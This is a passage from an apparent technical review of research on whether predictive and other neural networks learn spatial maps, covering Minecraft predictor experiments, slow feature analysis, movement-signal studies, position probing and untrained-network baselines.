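The preprint and the thesis both report a correlation of 0.827 for the predictor in both the corridor and the outdoor world. Other measures of fit differ. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the fitted and actual distributions are identical, is 0.429 outdoors and 0.250 in the corridor. The matching correlations could be a coincidence, but one may be a copying error, so it would be unwise to conclude from them that the network represents both worlds equally well.

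Gornet and Thomson also asked whether the network would learn a ring or a straight hallway that never repeats. The network's design largely determines the answer before training. Its latent state depends only on a fixed number of recent images, so two laps that end with the same images also end with the same latent state. The network therefore cannot carry a step count from one lap to the next, unlike the counter that never resets.

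In the outdoor world, ten past images were enough to produce the reported accuracy, and at 20 images per second they cover only half a second. If the corridor network had the same history, then once an agent had been inside a red room for more than half a second, the network would have no image of the previous room to help it distinguish that red room from another. Gornet and Thomson do not say how much history the corridor network received. Its low error suggests either that it received more or that the images contained other clues, such as a glimpse through a doorway.

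### Units that respond to one part of the world

Gornet and Thomson next looked at 128 individual units in the outdoor network's latent state. They counted a unit as active when its value was in the top 10% of its own range of recorded values, and plotted where the agent was at those moments. Many units were place-like, with most of their activity in one region.

They measured the size of each unit's region by fitting a two-dimensional Gaussian, a bell-shaped hill, to the unit's activity and taking the area where the Gaussian's density was at least 0.0005. The average area was 254.6 square blocks, or 9.8% of the world's 2,600, and 80% of the areas were below 352.6 square blocks.

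Comparing these areas with the full size of the world is misleading. The method calculates the area as A ln(2000/A), where A = 2π√|Σ| and Σ is the covariance matrix that describes how widely the hill spreads. A unit active evenly across the whole world would have A ≈ 1,361 and an area of about 524, not 2,600. The average unit's area is about half of 524, so the units do favour particular regions, but less sharply than "9.8% of the world" suggests.

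The regions overlap, and every block of the world has at least one active unit. In 87.6% of blocks, the combination of active units is unique. Elsewhere, the preprint says that the *number* of active units is unique in 87.6% of blocks, and the thesis repeats this. That is impossible, because 128 units allow only 129 different counts and there are 2,600 blocks.

To test whether the regions depended on particular trees, Gornet and Thomson moved the trees to random places in the forest. They compared each unit's old and new regions with the Jaccard index, which divides the area the two regions share by the area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. The result was 0.828. The regions changed a little inside the forest. Outside it, where nothing had moved, they did not change at all, which raises the overall figure.

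It is uncertain whether prediction produces these units. Gornet and Thomson tried two versions of the network, one with more channels in its middle layers than the other. Both versions predicted images about equally well, but the paper reports place-like units for the one with more channels, which was used throughout. Gornet and Thomson give no region sizes for the autoencoder's units. They also caution that such units are common in simpler networks and may be an artefact of simplified inputs or spatial coordinates.

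### Reading the way from one place to another

Animals can head straight for a goal if they can work out its direction and distance, an ability known as vector navigation. Gornet and Thomson tested whether the place-like units carry the necessary information. They wrote the activity at each position as a list of 128 ones and zeros, subtracted the list for one position from the list for another, and fitted a linear formula to the displacement between the two:

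x₁ − x₂ = W[z₁ − z₂] + b.

The matrix W and the vector b are fitted. The estimated distance was off by 7.89 blocks on average, with 80% of errors under 12.49 blocks. The estimated direction was off by 30.6° on average, with 80% of errors under 48.04°. Random guesses would be off by 90° on average. The correlation with the true value was 0.924 for direction and 0.718 for distance.

An agent that walked 20 blocks with a heading error of 30.6° would finish more than 10 blocks from its goal. This is hypothetical, because the experiment only fitted a formula to recorded data, and no agent used the formula to steer.

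The formula also shows less than the name "vector navigation" implies. If a linear probe can recover each position, so that x = Wz + c, then x₁ − x₂ = W(z₁ − z₂) follows by subtraction. Testing the formula is therefore close to testing whether a linear probe can recover position from the ones and zeros.

Gornet and Thomson also used a simpler measure that needs no fitted formula, the number of units active at only one of two positions. This count carried 0.542 bits of information about the real distance between the positions, compared with 0.627 bits for the full latent state. Most of the distance information therefore remains when each unit is reduced to on or off.

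### Prediction or a longer history?

Gornet and Thomson conclude that the prediction task is essential for building a map. But unlike the autoencoder, the predictor forecasts an image instead of reconstructing one, and it receives a sequence of images instead of a single image. Either difference could explain the results.

One test in the supplement to their paper helps to separate the two. They trained the probe on the encoder's output before it reached the attention module. The encoder was trained as part of the predictive network, but it processes each image separately. The probe's errors were much higher than before and similar to the autoencoder's.

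In another test, they trained predictors with one, five or ten past images as input. With one image, the probe's error was high in many parts of the world. With five, it was lower, and with ten, more than 80% of positions had an error below 7.3 blocks, as in the main experiment. With fewer past images, the errors approached those of the autoencoder.

The results leave one combination empty:

| Training task | One image | Ten images |
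|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the input | 80% of errors under 13.1 blocks | no experiment |
| Predict the next image | errors close to the autoencoder's | 80% of errors under 7.3 blocks |

The results differ a lot across the bottom row, where only the history changes, but only a little down the left column, where the task changes and the history stays at about one image. This suggests that history accounts for most of the overall difference. The task might still matter when the network has ten images, but only the missing experiment could show whether it does.

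That experiment would train a sequence autoencoder with the same encoder, attention module and latent state size as the predictor. It would receive the same ten images and reconstruct all of them from the latent state, because if it had to reconstruct only the latest image, it could ignore the other nine. A probe error close to the predictor's would mean that access to history was enough, and a clearly higher error would be evidence that prediction adds something.

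A control that takes less compute would keep the existing autoencoder and give the probe its codes for ten successive images side by side. If the probe then did as well as it does with the predictor, the predictor's advantage might be only that it stores several views in one place. The same control would be useful in the corridor, where a record of recent colours can identify a red room without prediction.

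Prediction could help because a predictor benefits from knowing what is about to appear from behind a tree or at the edge of the frame, while a network that reconstructs images only has to store what is already in view. But at 20 images per second, successive images are very similar, and a network could do fairly well by repeating the last one. Gornet and Thomson do not report the error this would give, so it is hard to tell how much the training rewarded knowledge of the layout.

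Another test used images recorded at 2 per second instead of 20. If the network still received ten images at a time, they now covered five seconds instead of half a second, and so a much longer stretch of the route. The probe's error nevertheless rose towards the autoencoder's. This fits the idea that the network relies more on small shifts between successive views, which help to reveal distance, than on a memory of the route. The result isn't conclusive, because widely spaced images also make the next image harder to predict.

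### The probe, and an independent re-test

Gornet and Thomson do not report testing an untrained network with random weights. The autoencoder is not a substitute, because it was also trained. Their results therefore do not show how close a probe could have come to the 5.04-block accuracy by reading an untrained network.

They also don't say whether they kept the probe's training and test positions apart. Images recorded a twentieth of a second apart are almost duplicates, so if such neighbours end up on both sides of the split, the probe can score well by matching each test image to a nearly identical training image. Both the predictor's and the autoencoder's errors would then look too small, although the gap between them might be real. The corridor error of 0.071 blocks, 70 times smaller than the outdoor one, would be especially worth rechecking with those positions kept apart.

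In a 2024 master's thesis at the University of Texas at Austin, *From Sensory Input to Cognitive Maps*, von Ebers retrained the predictor in the same outdoor Minecraft world and tested the probe on locations and views it had not encountered in training. The probe could still recover position from the network's latent state. This result changed little when the agent moved in other ways, whether the probe was a small convolutional network or a linear one.

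Von Ebers nevertheless concludes that the network has no map. On this view, the attention module combines visual features from recent images, and the probe does better because it in effect receives several images instead of one. The latent state would then describe the recent view in detail without representing how places relate to each other.

For the main evidence, von Ebers varied how randomly the agent changed speed and turned, recording 32,510 images at each level of randomness. In some versions, the head could also turn independently of the body. More randomness made the next image harder to predict but had little effect on the probe's accuracy. Von Ebers argues that if the network worked by inferring a location and moving it forward one step, unpredictable steps should have made the location less accurate too.

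This argument is weaker than it appears, because an agent can know exactly where it is without knowing where it will go next. In Gornet and Thomson's derivation, inferring the past path and predicting the next step are separate operations, and random steps mainly affect the prediction. A network that only combines visual features would be expected to produce this result, but a network that encodes its current location well could also produce it.

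The re-test also conflicts with another result in Gornet and Thomson's supplement. When they gave the agent random turns, with a standard deviation of 30° per second, the probe's error rose towards the autoencoder's. Von Ebers used more extreme movements and found no such effect. Possible explanations include more even coverage of the world and differences in the training data and the probe. Neither result safely supports a claim about how movement affects the code until someone repeats both versions with the same probe.

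Later chapters of von Ebers's thesis give the network the agent's speed and turning as well, and examine what its place-like units do.

### A walking robot and two untested algorithms

Gornet defended the doctoral thesis in July 2026. Its second chapter repeats the Minecraft and corridor experiments without adding the missing controls. The one new experiment, in the third chapter, involves no images and no place to map. It uses a humanoid robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The robot had already learned to walk, run and jump, and a network learned to predict its future joint angles and velocities from past ones. The network had the same design as before, except that simpler layers replaced the image encoder and decoder. It did not receive the robot's position or orientation in the world.

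Gornet then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to plot the latent states in two dimensions. Walking, running and jumping occupied separate regions, and the states formed loops that followed the repeating cycle of each gait. Gornet interprets this as a learned map of the body's movements.

The thesis gives only the plots, with no probe errors, distance correlations or comparison network. Joint angles repeat with every stride, so a plot of the raw inputs might contain the same loops. Without that plot for comparison, the experiment illustrates the idea but adds little evidence for it.

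The fourth chapter proposes two uses for a learned map. For planning, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) would receive the latent state instead of the raw image, so it could tell apart places that look alike. For exploration, the agent would keep a list of latent states at the edge of the territory it knows. It would replay a stored route to one of them, explore from there and add what it found to the list.

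Gornet proves that, in a finite world, a simplified version of this exploration method finishes after at most as many rounds as there are connections between places. The proof assumes that the agent has a correct map of the explored part after every round. This assumption relies on the mapping theorem, which fails for walks of fixed length.

The practical version identifies unexplored territory partly by finding latent states far from all the others. This requires latent distances to be reliable across the whole world, but the Minecraft experiment compared them with real distances only over stretches of 100 images. Gornet gives the steps of both algorithms but no results, so it is still unknown whether an agent could navigate using the latent state this network learns.

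## Experiments that add or remove a sense of movement

The Minecraft network received only images, but the agent's movement determined their order. Several models of how maps arise from the senses also use a self-motion signal, either as an input or to compute an extra training target. Judging how much images contribute on their own requires knowing what each network received and what happened when researchers removed the movement signal.

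### Images alone, without any memory

Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, trained a network on images from a simulated rat's viewpoint. The network received one camera image at a time, with no movement signal and no memory of earlier images. Each image covered 320° of the rat's surroundings in 40 by 320 colour pixels, or 38,400 numbers. The network had to extract from them two numbers for the rat's position and one for its heading.

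Their method, slow feature analysis, exploits a difference in speed. A single pixel can change completely when the rat turns its head slightly, while the rat's position in the room changes slowly. The method looks for functions g of the image x whose outputs y(t) = g(x(t)) vary as slowly as possible, as measured by

Δ(y) = ⟨(dy/dt)²⟩,

the average squared rate of change. Every output must have mean zero and variance one, which rules out a constant. The outputs must also be uncorrelated, so that the second doesn't repeat the first. Time matters only during training. The finished network computes its outputs from a single image, so it can't make them slow by averaging over earlier ones.

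Which variable changes more slowly depends on how the rat moves. Suppose it walks up and down the room once every 60 seconds and turns its head full circle every 5 seconds. A sine wave with variance one and period T has Δ = (2π/T)², which gives about 0.011 for position and 1.58 for heading. Slow feature analysis would therefore extract position first. If the two periods were swapped, it would extract heading first, even with the same room and camera.

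In simulations, after a final step that left few units active at a time, the network had place-like units if the rat turned its head quickly relative to how fast it moved, and heading units if it turned its head slowly. When the rat kept looking at one spot on the wall while walking, the units responded to the spot in view, wherever the rat stood. *Bio-inspired visual self-localization in real world scenarios using Slow Feature Analysis* (2018) notes that mapping real places with a position code that ignores heading requires a lot of rotation relative to travel.

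A movement signal could also affect training without entering the network, by selecting the images used for training. If the rat's head has to stay within 90° of its direction of travel, the rat must turn at every wall, so the recording always contains a lot of rotation. Reducing the share of rotation requires discarding the stretches where turning dominates. Franzius and colleagues suggest that a real rat could do this by learning less when its sense of balance registers a quick turn.

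Like the single-image autoencoders discussed earlier, a network without memory cannot distinguish places that look alike, and it also needs light. *Modeling place field activity with hierarchical slow feature analysis* (Schönfeld and Wiskott, 2015) reproduced the main findings of six rat studies from raw visual input, but the approach only covers experiments with the lights on. This kind of model cannot explain how real place cells keep their firing patterns for several minutes without outside cues.

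### Networks that also receive actions

The Minecraft experiment did not show whether the prediction task or the longer history produced the better position code. Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations*, came closer to separating the two. They trained the same recurrent network on the same input sequences, either to predict the next observation or to reproduce the current one. The agent moved around a square arena of 64 by 64 locations and observed the colour and distance of the wall along five lines of sight. The network also received the agent's action, either a step in one of eight fixed directions or no step.

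Units became tuned to location when the network's task was prediction, but not when it was reproduction. The researchers repeated the comparison with 50 smaller networks per task, and position was again much easier to read from the main directions of variation in the predictive networks. Twelve more control networks supported this conclusion, which the researchers limit to linear measures.

This still isn't the experiment missing from the Minecraft study, because the network only has to reproduce the current observation, which requires no history. The actions matter too, because they refer to fixed directions. Adding them up therefore gives the agent's displacement, and each one also indicates roughly which way the agent is facing.

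A simpler task in the same paper shows how actions can produce a regular map. The researchers arranged 25 states in a square grid and gave each state its own random set of five cards, so the cards contained no information about the grid. At each step the agent stayed where it was or moved to one of the four neighbouring states, and a small network without memory predicted the next cards from the current cards and the action. The network's hidden activity formed a grid, even though it could have memorised all 125 combinations of state and action separately.

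For state s and action a, the trained network's hidden activity is

x = tanh(wₛ + wₐ + b),

where wₛ and wₐ are learned vectors for the state and the action, and b is a learned offset. Let s′ be the state north of s. Going north from s and staying put in s′ both lead to s′, so both require the same prediction. If the network uses the same hidden activity in both cases, then w(s) + w(north) = w(s′) + w(stay), and therefore

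w(s′) − w(s) = w(north) − w(stay).

The right-hand side is the same for every s, so each step north shifts the state's vector by the same amount, which gives an evenly spaced grid. The task doesn't require the network to use the same hidden activity in both cases, but it did in all the simulations.

When Recanatesi and colleagues withheld the actions, part of the grid still appeared, but it was distorted. Without them, the network could learn only from which cards tended to follow which. Away from the edges, two adjacent states share two possible next states, and so do two diagonal neighbours. States two steps apart in a straight line share one, and states farther apart share none. One-step prediction therefore shows which states are close, but it gives little direct information about longer distances and doesn't indicate which steps go in the same direction.

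More recent models often predict the next latent state instead of the next image. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained one on pixels and actions. An encoder turns each image into a latent state z, and a predictor estimates the next latent state ẑ from recent ones and the action. Training minimises

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λR(Z).

With the first term alone, the network could succeed by giving every image the same latent state. The second term, R, prevents this by pushing the set of latent states, Z, towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions. The constant λ sets the weight of R.

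Maes and colleagues probed the latent space for physical quantities and report that it encodes meaningful physical structure. In their tasks, such as a robot arm moving a cube or an agent going from one room to another, the image shows the scene from outside, so positions are visible in every frame. A probe that recovers these positions therefore doesn't show that the network has inferred an unseen location, such as that of a moving camera.

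### Smooth signals instead of camera images

Reconstruction can produce place-like units under other conditions. In *Time Makes Space*, Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent autoencoder with no movement signal. Its inputs were synthetic signals, not images. Each signal was a random pattern across the floor, blurred so that it changed gradually from place to place, and the agent received every pattern's value at its current location. The researchers added noise, hid some of the values and trained the network to restore the complete set, while limiting the network's total activity.

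About 10% of the hidden units were active, and about 80% of those had a spatial information score above 5, compared with 0.29 for the input signals. This autoencoder had to fill in gaps, whereas the one used by Recanatesi and colleagues received everything it had to output, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. The need to supply missing information may be what matters, whether or not that information lies in the future. The two studies also differ in their observations, their movement signals and the limit on activity, so the comparison only makes this plausible.

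*Time Makes Space* attributes the units to smoothly changing input. Nearby places produce similar inputs, so a unit that responds to one input also responds to similar ones, and its activity covers a patch of floor. The paper predicts that such patches would form even without recurrent connections, and that rapidly changing input would disrupt them.

*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2026) used similar signals but added movement and changed the task to predicting the complete set of signals at the next step. The network received 1,024 signals, with 20% of the values hidden by default, along with the agent's speed and how far it had turned since the previous step. Half of the network's 2,048 units received these inputs directly, and the other half received activity only from other units.

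The network also had to follow Dale's law, a rule from neuroscience that each neuron either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits all of them. In the model, all of a unit's outgoing weights therefore had the same sign. After training, the network had 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like ones.

To identify grid-like units, the researchers compared each unit's activity map with shifted copies of itself. For a triangular grid, this produces six peaks around a centre. They then rotated the result by various angles and calculated its correlation ρ with the unrotated version:

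grid score = min(ρ₆₀, ρ₁₂₀) − max(ρ₃₀, ρ₉₀, ρ₁₅₀).

A triangular grid looks the same after a turn of 60° or 120° but not after one of 30°, 90° or 150°, so its score is high. The count of 58 uses a threshold of 0.3, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the count to 542. The count also varied widely between networks. Ten networks with different random seeds averaged 30.0 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19.2. The number of place-like units varied much less, with a mean of 299.4 and a standard deviation of 4.9.

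Without the sign constraint, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3, and the units that remained had stripes or irregular patches. When Wang and colleagues let each unit learn a constant offset to its input, no grid-like units remained, although place-like units still formed. When they removed the movement input, both kinds of unit still formed, though they give no counts for this test. The grid-like units therefore seem to depend more on constraints inside the network than on a sense of movement.

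The synthetic signals help explain why the network could work without a sense of movement. The arena is 220 cm wide, the blur has a width σ of 6 to 12 cm, and the agent moves about 2 cm per step on average. For a Gaussian blur, the correlation between a signal's values at two points a distance d apart is exp(−d²/4σ²). At 2 cm this is between 0.97 and 0.99, and at 20 cm it is between 0.06 and 0.50. The input therefore already contains information about how far the agent has moved, at least over short distances, because the signals change more when it moves farther.

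These signals are much easier to learn from than camera images. They depend only on location, whereas camera images change when the agent turns on the spot. With over a thousand signals, two places are also very unlikely to produce the same observation. The experiment shows that prediction can produce place-like and grid-like units from smooth, distinctive signals, but a network that learns from a camera must first extract similar signals from its images.

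In another test, the agent had to follow a hairpin maze in the same area. The grid patterns broke up from corridor to corridor, then gradually recovered after the agent returned to the open arena and training continued. Restricted movement may partly explain this, but the researchers also stopped the signals from blurring across the maze walls, which changed the observations.

### Adding movement to the Minecraft experiment

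Yu and colleagues returned to camera images. Their network has the same type of encoder, attention module and image decoder as Gornet and Thomson's, and receives ten images at a time. They add movement through a separate path-integration module, in three stages:

1. They train the module on simulated rat walks in a small square arena. It receives the rat's velocity and learns to output the activity of simulated place cells, which the researchers calculate from the rat's true position.
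2. They freeze the module and give it the velocities recorded in Minecraft. At each step it outputs a position code, pₜ.
3. They train the image network to predict both the next image and this position code.

The image network thus minimises

L = L(image) + λ Σ KL(p̂ₜ ‖ pₜ),

where L(image) is the squared error of the predicted images, p̂ₜ is the network's estimate of the position code, and λ sets how much the second task counts. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two codes.

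After training, the network computes its latent state from images alone, without the module. But training also used velocities from the Minecraft world and, through the module, true positions from the simulated arena.

The module also resets its position to (0, 0) at the start of every ten-image sequence, so its code represents displacement since the first image, not location in the world, like the relative camera poses described earlier. The network can learn from the constraint how far it has moved, but it must still use the images to work out where it is.

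Yu and colleagues tested this in three Minecraft worlds. One contains two identical rooms with a few coloured flags and otherwise nearly indistinguishable views. Another is an indoor space with changing light, weather and a moving minecart. The third is Gornet and Thomson's world of forest, cave and river. The constraint reduced the errors as follows:

| World | Position error | Next-image error |
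|---|---|---|
| Identical rooms | down 14.1% | down 41.8% |
| Changing indoor space | down 5.1% | down 14.0% |
| Forest, cave and river | down 16.0% | down 14.7% |

The constraint also helped keep neighbouring places close together in the latent space, although not always at the smallest scale. Better image prediction did not always lead to better position estimates. Simple velocity inputs reduced the next-image error in the identical rooms by 43.0%, slightly more than the full module did. Yet neither these inputs nor a more conventional path-integration module reduced the position error in all three worlds, and both increased it in some cases.

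The reduction in position error is also sensitive to the training settings. In the identical rooms, the error fell by 8.9% with λ = 0.1, by 14.1% with λ = 0.2 and by 3.4% with λ = 0.3. When the researchers replaced the KL divergence with a squared error, the position error rose by 3%. These figures are averages over the last 20 training passes, not over repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

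Yu and colleagues argue that the benefit goes beyond what an extra training task would provide. They do not report a control with velocities taken from unrelated walks, which would test this by giving the network a second target of the same kind but without the correct movement.

Another experiment applied the method to a four-legged robot that had to identify the nearest landmark and walk to it. The network with the constraint succeeded in nine of ten trials, and the one without it in four. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The network only had to recognise the landmark, and the robot then followed a stored route, so the trials provide little evidence about whether the network had a map of the whole area.

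### Movement without images

The opposite experiment removes vision. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in scans of real buildings. Each agent received the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, and its previous action. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress towards the goal and for reaching it.

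In buildings it had never visited, the agent reached the goal in 95.1% of trials. It scored 62.9% for path efficiency, where 100% means taking the shortest route every time and a failed trial counts as zero. Without memory, it almost never succeeded. Its performance kept improving until its memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel.

The sensor added up these agents' movements perfectly and gave them the resulting position, so they did not need to learn coordinates. They lacked the layout of walls and open space, which they could discover only by bumping into things. The study is evidence that a network can build a record of obstacles when it is given its position.

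To find out what the agent remembered, Wijmans and colleagues copied its final memory into a second agent, which then made the same trip. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, 22 points higher than the first agent's. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network, reached about 72%, so the trained memory accounts for 13 of the 22 points. It helped just as much on the return trip, and the second agent took shortcuts through areas the first had never crossed.

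The researchers also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. The predicted and true plans overlapped by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for an untrained network that had followed the same path. When the agents also had a depth camera, the trained agent's overlap was 40.1%, slightly below its untrained counterpart's 42.9%, but it scored higher on another measure (61.8% to 53.1%). An agent that can see the walls may have less need to remember them, so adding vision doesn't necessarily make a map easier to find in its memory.

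### When images are enough

The studies differ in whether a single observation could identify the agent's location, which matters as much as whether they include movement:

| Study | Movement signal | Does one observation identify the location? |
|---|---|---|
| Franzius and colleagues | none | yes, if views are distinct |
| Recanatesi and colleagues, card task | actions, then none | yes |
| Wang and colleagues (2024) | none | yes, apart from noise and hidden values |
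| Wang and colleagues (2026) | speed and turning, then none | yes, apart from hidden values |
| Yu and colleagues | velocity, during training | often not in the identical rooms |
| Wijmans and colleagues | position and heading | no images, but the sensor gives the position |

In the experiments where a spatial code formed without a movement signal, the observations were distinctive. A network can then use their order in time to work out which belong close together, without having to tell look-alike places apart. Results from the card task suggest that, in such cases, movement mainly makes the map more regular.

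Even when views are distinct, the recording needs to include many places, several directions of view at each place, and enough turning to link those views in time. If a camera always faces north in one part of a room and south in another, a network cannot separate position from heading. The results with slow feature analysis show that changing only the movement pattern can replace a code for place with a code for heading.

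If places look alike, the image sequence must go back far enough to include something that distinguishes them, even when the network is also given displacement. In the identical rooms used by Yu and colleagues, if all ten images show similar stretches of wall, knowing how far the agent has moved since the first image doesn't reveal which room it is in. A movement signal helps only if the network remembers a known location and has tracked the agent's movements since then. Images can also show how far the agent has moved and turned, but images of a blank wall may show neither, so a separate movement signal helps most there.

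## Reading position out of a network, and what untrained networks already show

Most evidence that a network contains a map starts with a probe, a model trained to predict position from the network's activations. A low probe error proves little on its own, because probes can often recover position from networks that have learned nothing about the place, even networks with random weights. The error has to be compared with a baseline, and what it shows depends on which baseline is used.

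### How to probe for position

The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that nothing afterwards can change its weights.
2. Run it on images from known positions, and record the latent state z and the true position x for each.
3. Divide the recordings into a training part and a test part by place, so that all the views from one patch of floor go into the same part.
4. Fit a read-out to the training part. The simplest is linear, x̂ = Wz + b, usually with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression). The usual alternative is a small network with one or two hidden layers.
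5. Measure the error on the test part in metres, blocks or whatever unit the place has.

Researchers often skip the third step and divide the images at random, which puts near-duplicates from the same second of video into both parts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoid this by keeping whole recordings together. They trained the probe on 80% of the 1,000 recordings they collected and tested it on the rest. *RigidBench* (2026), a test of physics in video generators, likewise keeps each video on one side of the split. Two walks can still cross the same spot, so a probe for position needs the stricter division by place.

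Many papers give only R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true positions. Similar R² values can hide large differences in error. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, retrained LeWorldModel, the model by Maes and colleagues, on a simple task in which an agent moves between two rooms. A linear probe recovered the agent's position with an R² of 0.9977. Singh had logged values between 0.9305 and 0.9974 for the same networks during training. The typical error is √(1 − R²) standard deviations of the true positions, which is about 26% of a standard deviation at 0.9305 and 5% at 0.9974.

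Most of that spread came from differences between the probes. The probe in the logs was trained on far fewer examples, and when Singh tested two of the networks on the same frames with the same protocol, their scores differed by 0.0006. Probe scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the protocols match.

### Why random units carry position

Take a corridor four metres long and two units of an untrained network. The units receive the view, and the view depends on the position x, so each unit's activity is some function of x. Suppose the random weights happen to make these functions

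h₁ = cos(0.4x) and h₂ = cos(0.7x + 1).

A linear probe fitted to an untrained network at 0, 2 and 4 metres is x̂ = 3.19 − 2.69h₁ − 0.93h₂. At 1 and 3 metres, where the probe had no labels, it predicts 0.83 and 3.14 metres, both within 20 centimetres of the true position.

If the activities change ten times as fast, as cos(4x) and cos(7x + 1), a new probe still fits the three training positions exactly. But it estimates 3.63 metres for an agent at 1 metre, and −0.58 metres, which is outside the corridor, for an agent at 3 metres. The first probe worked because the activities changed gradually between the labelled positions. With hundreds of units instead of two, a probe can combine many more curves, so it can work even when individual curves change less gradually.

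In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) state that if position is a smooth enough function of a network's input, then position can almost always be read out linearly, to any chosen accuracy, from a sufficiently wide random network. This condition fails in the two red rooms of the five-room ring when the network receives only the current image. The rooms look alike, so the image doesn't determine position, and making the network wider doesn't help.

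They also used a simulation to measure how wide an untrained network must be for a linear probe to recover position. They turned points on a square into 256 random waves and passed these through a small network with random weights. With about 100 units, the probe recovered the points almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network.

Pictures are harder. The same researchers drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, with four people and two animals in each scene, and probed for the figures' positions. From DINOv3, a vision network trained on unlabelled images, a linear probe reached an average R² of 0.88. From the same architecture with random weights it reached 0.33, so training clearly helped. But when the researchers chose the ridge penalty by cross-validation instead of fixing it in advance, the random network rose to 0.66. A badly tuned probe can thus make a null model look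 much weaker than it is. (These are positions of objects within a picture, not of the camera, so the figures don't carry over directly to an agent in a room.)

Kutluozen and colleagues propose also running the regression in reverse, predicting the activations from the position and calculating the share of their total variance that the position explains. If one unit out of 100 equals x and the other 99 vary just as much for unrelated reasons, an ordinary probe scores 1 and the reverse probe scores 0.01. On the drawn scenes, DINOv3 had a reverse score of 0.18 and its random version 0.02. This difference is roughly tenfold, compared with a ratio of about 1.4 for the ordinary probe with the tuned penalty.

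The reverse score has a serious drawback for cognitive maps, because it is high only for codes that are linear in position. In a corridor with 100 places, 100 units that are each active in exactly one place form a perfect place code, yet their reverse score is also about 0.01. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a code along a curved surface scores low. A high score is therefore informative, but a low one shouldn't count against a network with place-like units.

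### Object-recognition networks in a virtual laboratory

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, tested how well networks with no spatial training encode an agent's own position. They built a virtual laboratory in the game engine Unity and let the agent move on a 17 by 17 grid of points in a square area inside it. At each of the 289 points, the agent took 24 pictures, turning 15° between them, for a total of 6,936 images.

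The researchers fed each image separately into VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, three networks designed to recognise objects. The first two apply the same small filters across the whole image, and the third is a transformer. The researchers used two versions of each, one trained on photographs and one with random weights. None of the networks had been trained on images of the laboratory or given any information about movement.

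Linear probes then estimated the agent's location, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall. Luo and colleagues trained the probes on all the views from a random sample of locations and tested them on the remaining locations. For comparison, they calculated the errors from guessing at random and from always giving a central value, such as the middle of the area. With labels from only 30% of the locations, the probes did far better than either guess on all three tasks for every network, trained or untrained.

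Luo and colleagues present the errors for the individual networks as graphs, without stating the values. They describe this pattern:

| Network | Trained on photographs | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | middle and late layers best, last-but-one layer worse | low errors, but higher than in the trained version |
| ResNet-50 | middle and late layers best | every layer beats both guesses |
| ViT-B/16 | all layers about equally good | all layers about equally good, and all beat both guesses |

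Dividing the data by location makes this a fairer test than dividing the images at random, but it still tests the probe only over short distances. Neighbouring grid points are one sixteenth of the area's width apart. If 30% of locations have labels, the chance that none of a location's eight neighbours has one is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. So for most test locations, the probe had already trained on a neighbouring location with a similar view, as in the corridor example. Luo and colleagues also don't report a result for a probe on the raw pixels, so it isn't clear whether the random layers made position easier to read or only preserved information already in the pixels.

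Next they checked the units against criteria neuroscientists use for cells. A place unit must have a patch of activity that covers at least 10 pixels of its activity map and at most half of the area. A border unit must respond much more strongly near one wall than in the centre. For heading, they took an arrow in each of the 24 directions, with its length set to the unit's average activity in that direction, and averaged the arrows. A long average arrow means that the unit responds most strongly to one heading.

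Many units in VGG-16 met these criteria, and most of these met more than one, typically place and heading. Layers with more such units did not clearly give better position estimates.

Luo and colleagues then removed increasing proportions of the most place-like units and trained a new probe on the rest. The error hardly changed, and removing the same number of random units had a similar effect. The results were the same when they removed the best heading and border units. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original probe raised the error more, but a new probe could still recover position after they had removed a large share of those units.

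Because they trained a new probe after each removal, these removals show that information about position is spread across many units. They don't show which units a network would need in order to use that information, since the networks had no spatial task and so no behaviour that the removals could disrupt.

### The reviewers and the null hypothesis

The journal eLife published three reviews alongside *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*. Its editors called the findings important but the direct evidence for the conclusion incomplete, and the reviewers raised several objections:

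- There is only one room, and the walls around the agent have strong, distinctive lines. Simple visual filters could use these to identify a position, and the result might not hold elsewhere.
- Rodents' spatial cells keep working in the dark, where a network that depends on images would have nothing to go on.
- The tuning is weak by the standards of brain research. Most of the tuned units also depend on heading, and some "border" units seem to respond to a wall seen from one particular angle. Few units respond to place whatever the heading.
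- Reading position from a large number of weakly tuned units is unsurprising, and it is not a test of spatial cognition. To show that place-like units are superfluous, one would need a network that navigates, and would have to damage those units and see whether it still finds its way.
- The paper ignores experiments on animals in which researchers manipulated spatial cells and changed behaviour.

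Luo and colleagues replied that they had offered the networks as a null hypothesis, and that the reviewers had mistaken them for a model of the brain. If a system with no spatial purpose contains units that pass the usual criteria, passing them is weak evidence that a unit has a spatial purpose. One reviewer had objected that training a probe with spatial errors turns an object recogniser into a navigation system. Luo and colleagues answered that linear read-outs are standard practice in neuroscience, and that the result also held for untrained networks. They planned to blur the images and vary the environment, but eLife lists the paper as not revised.

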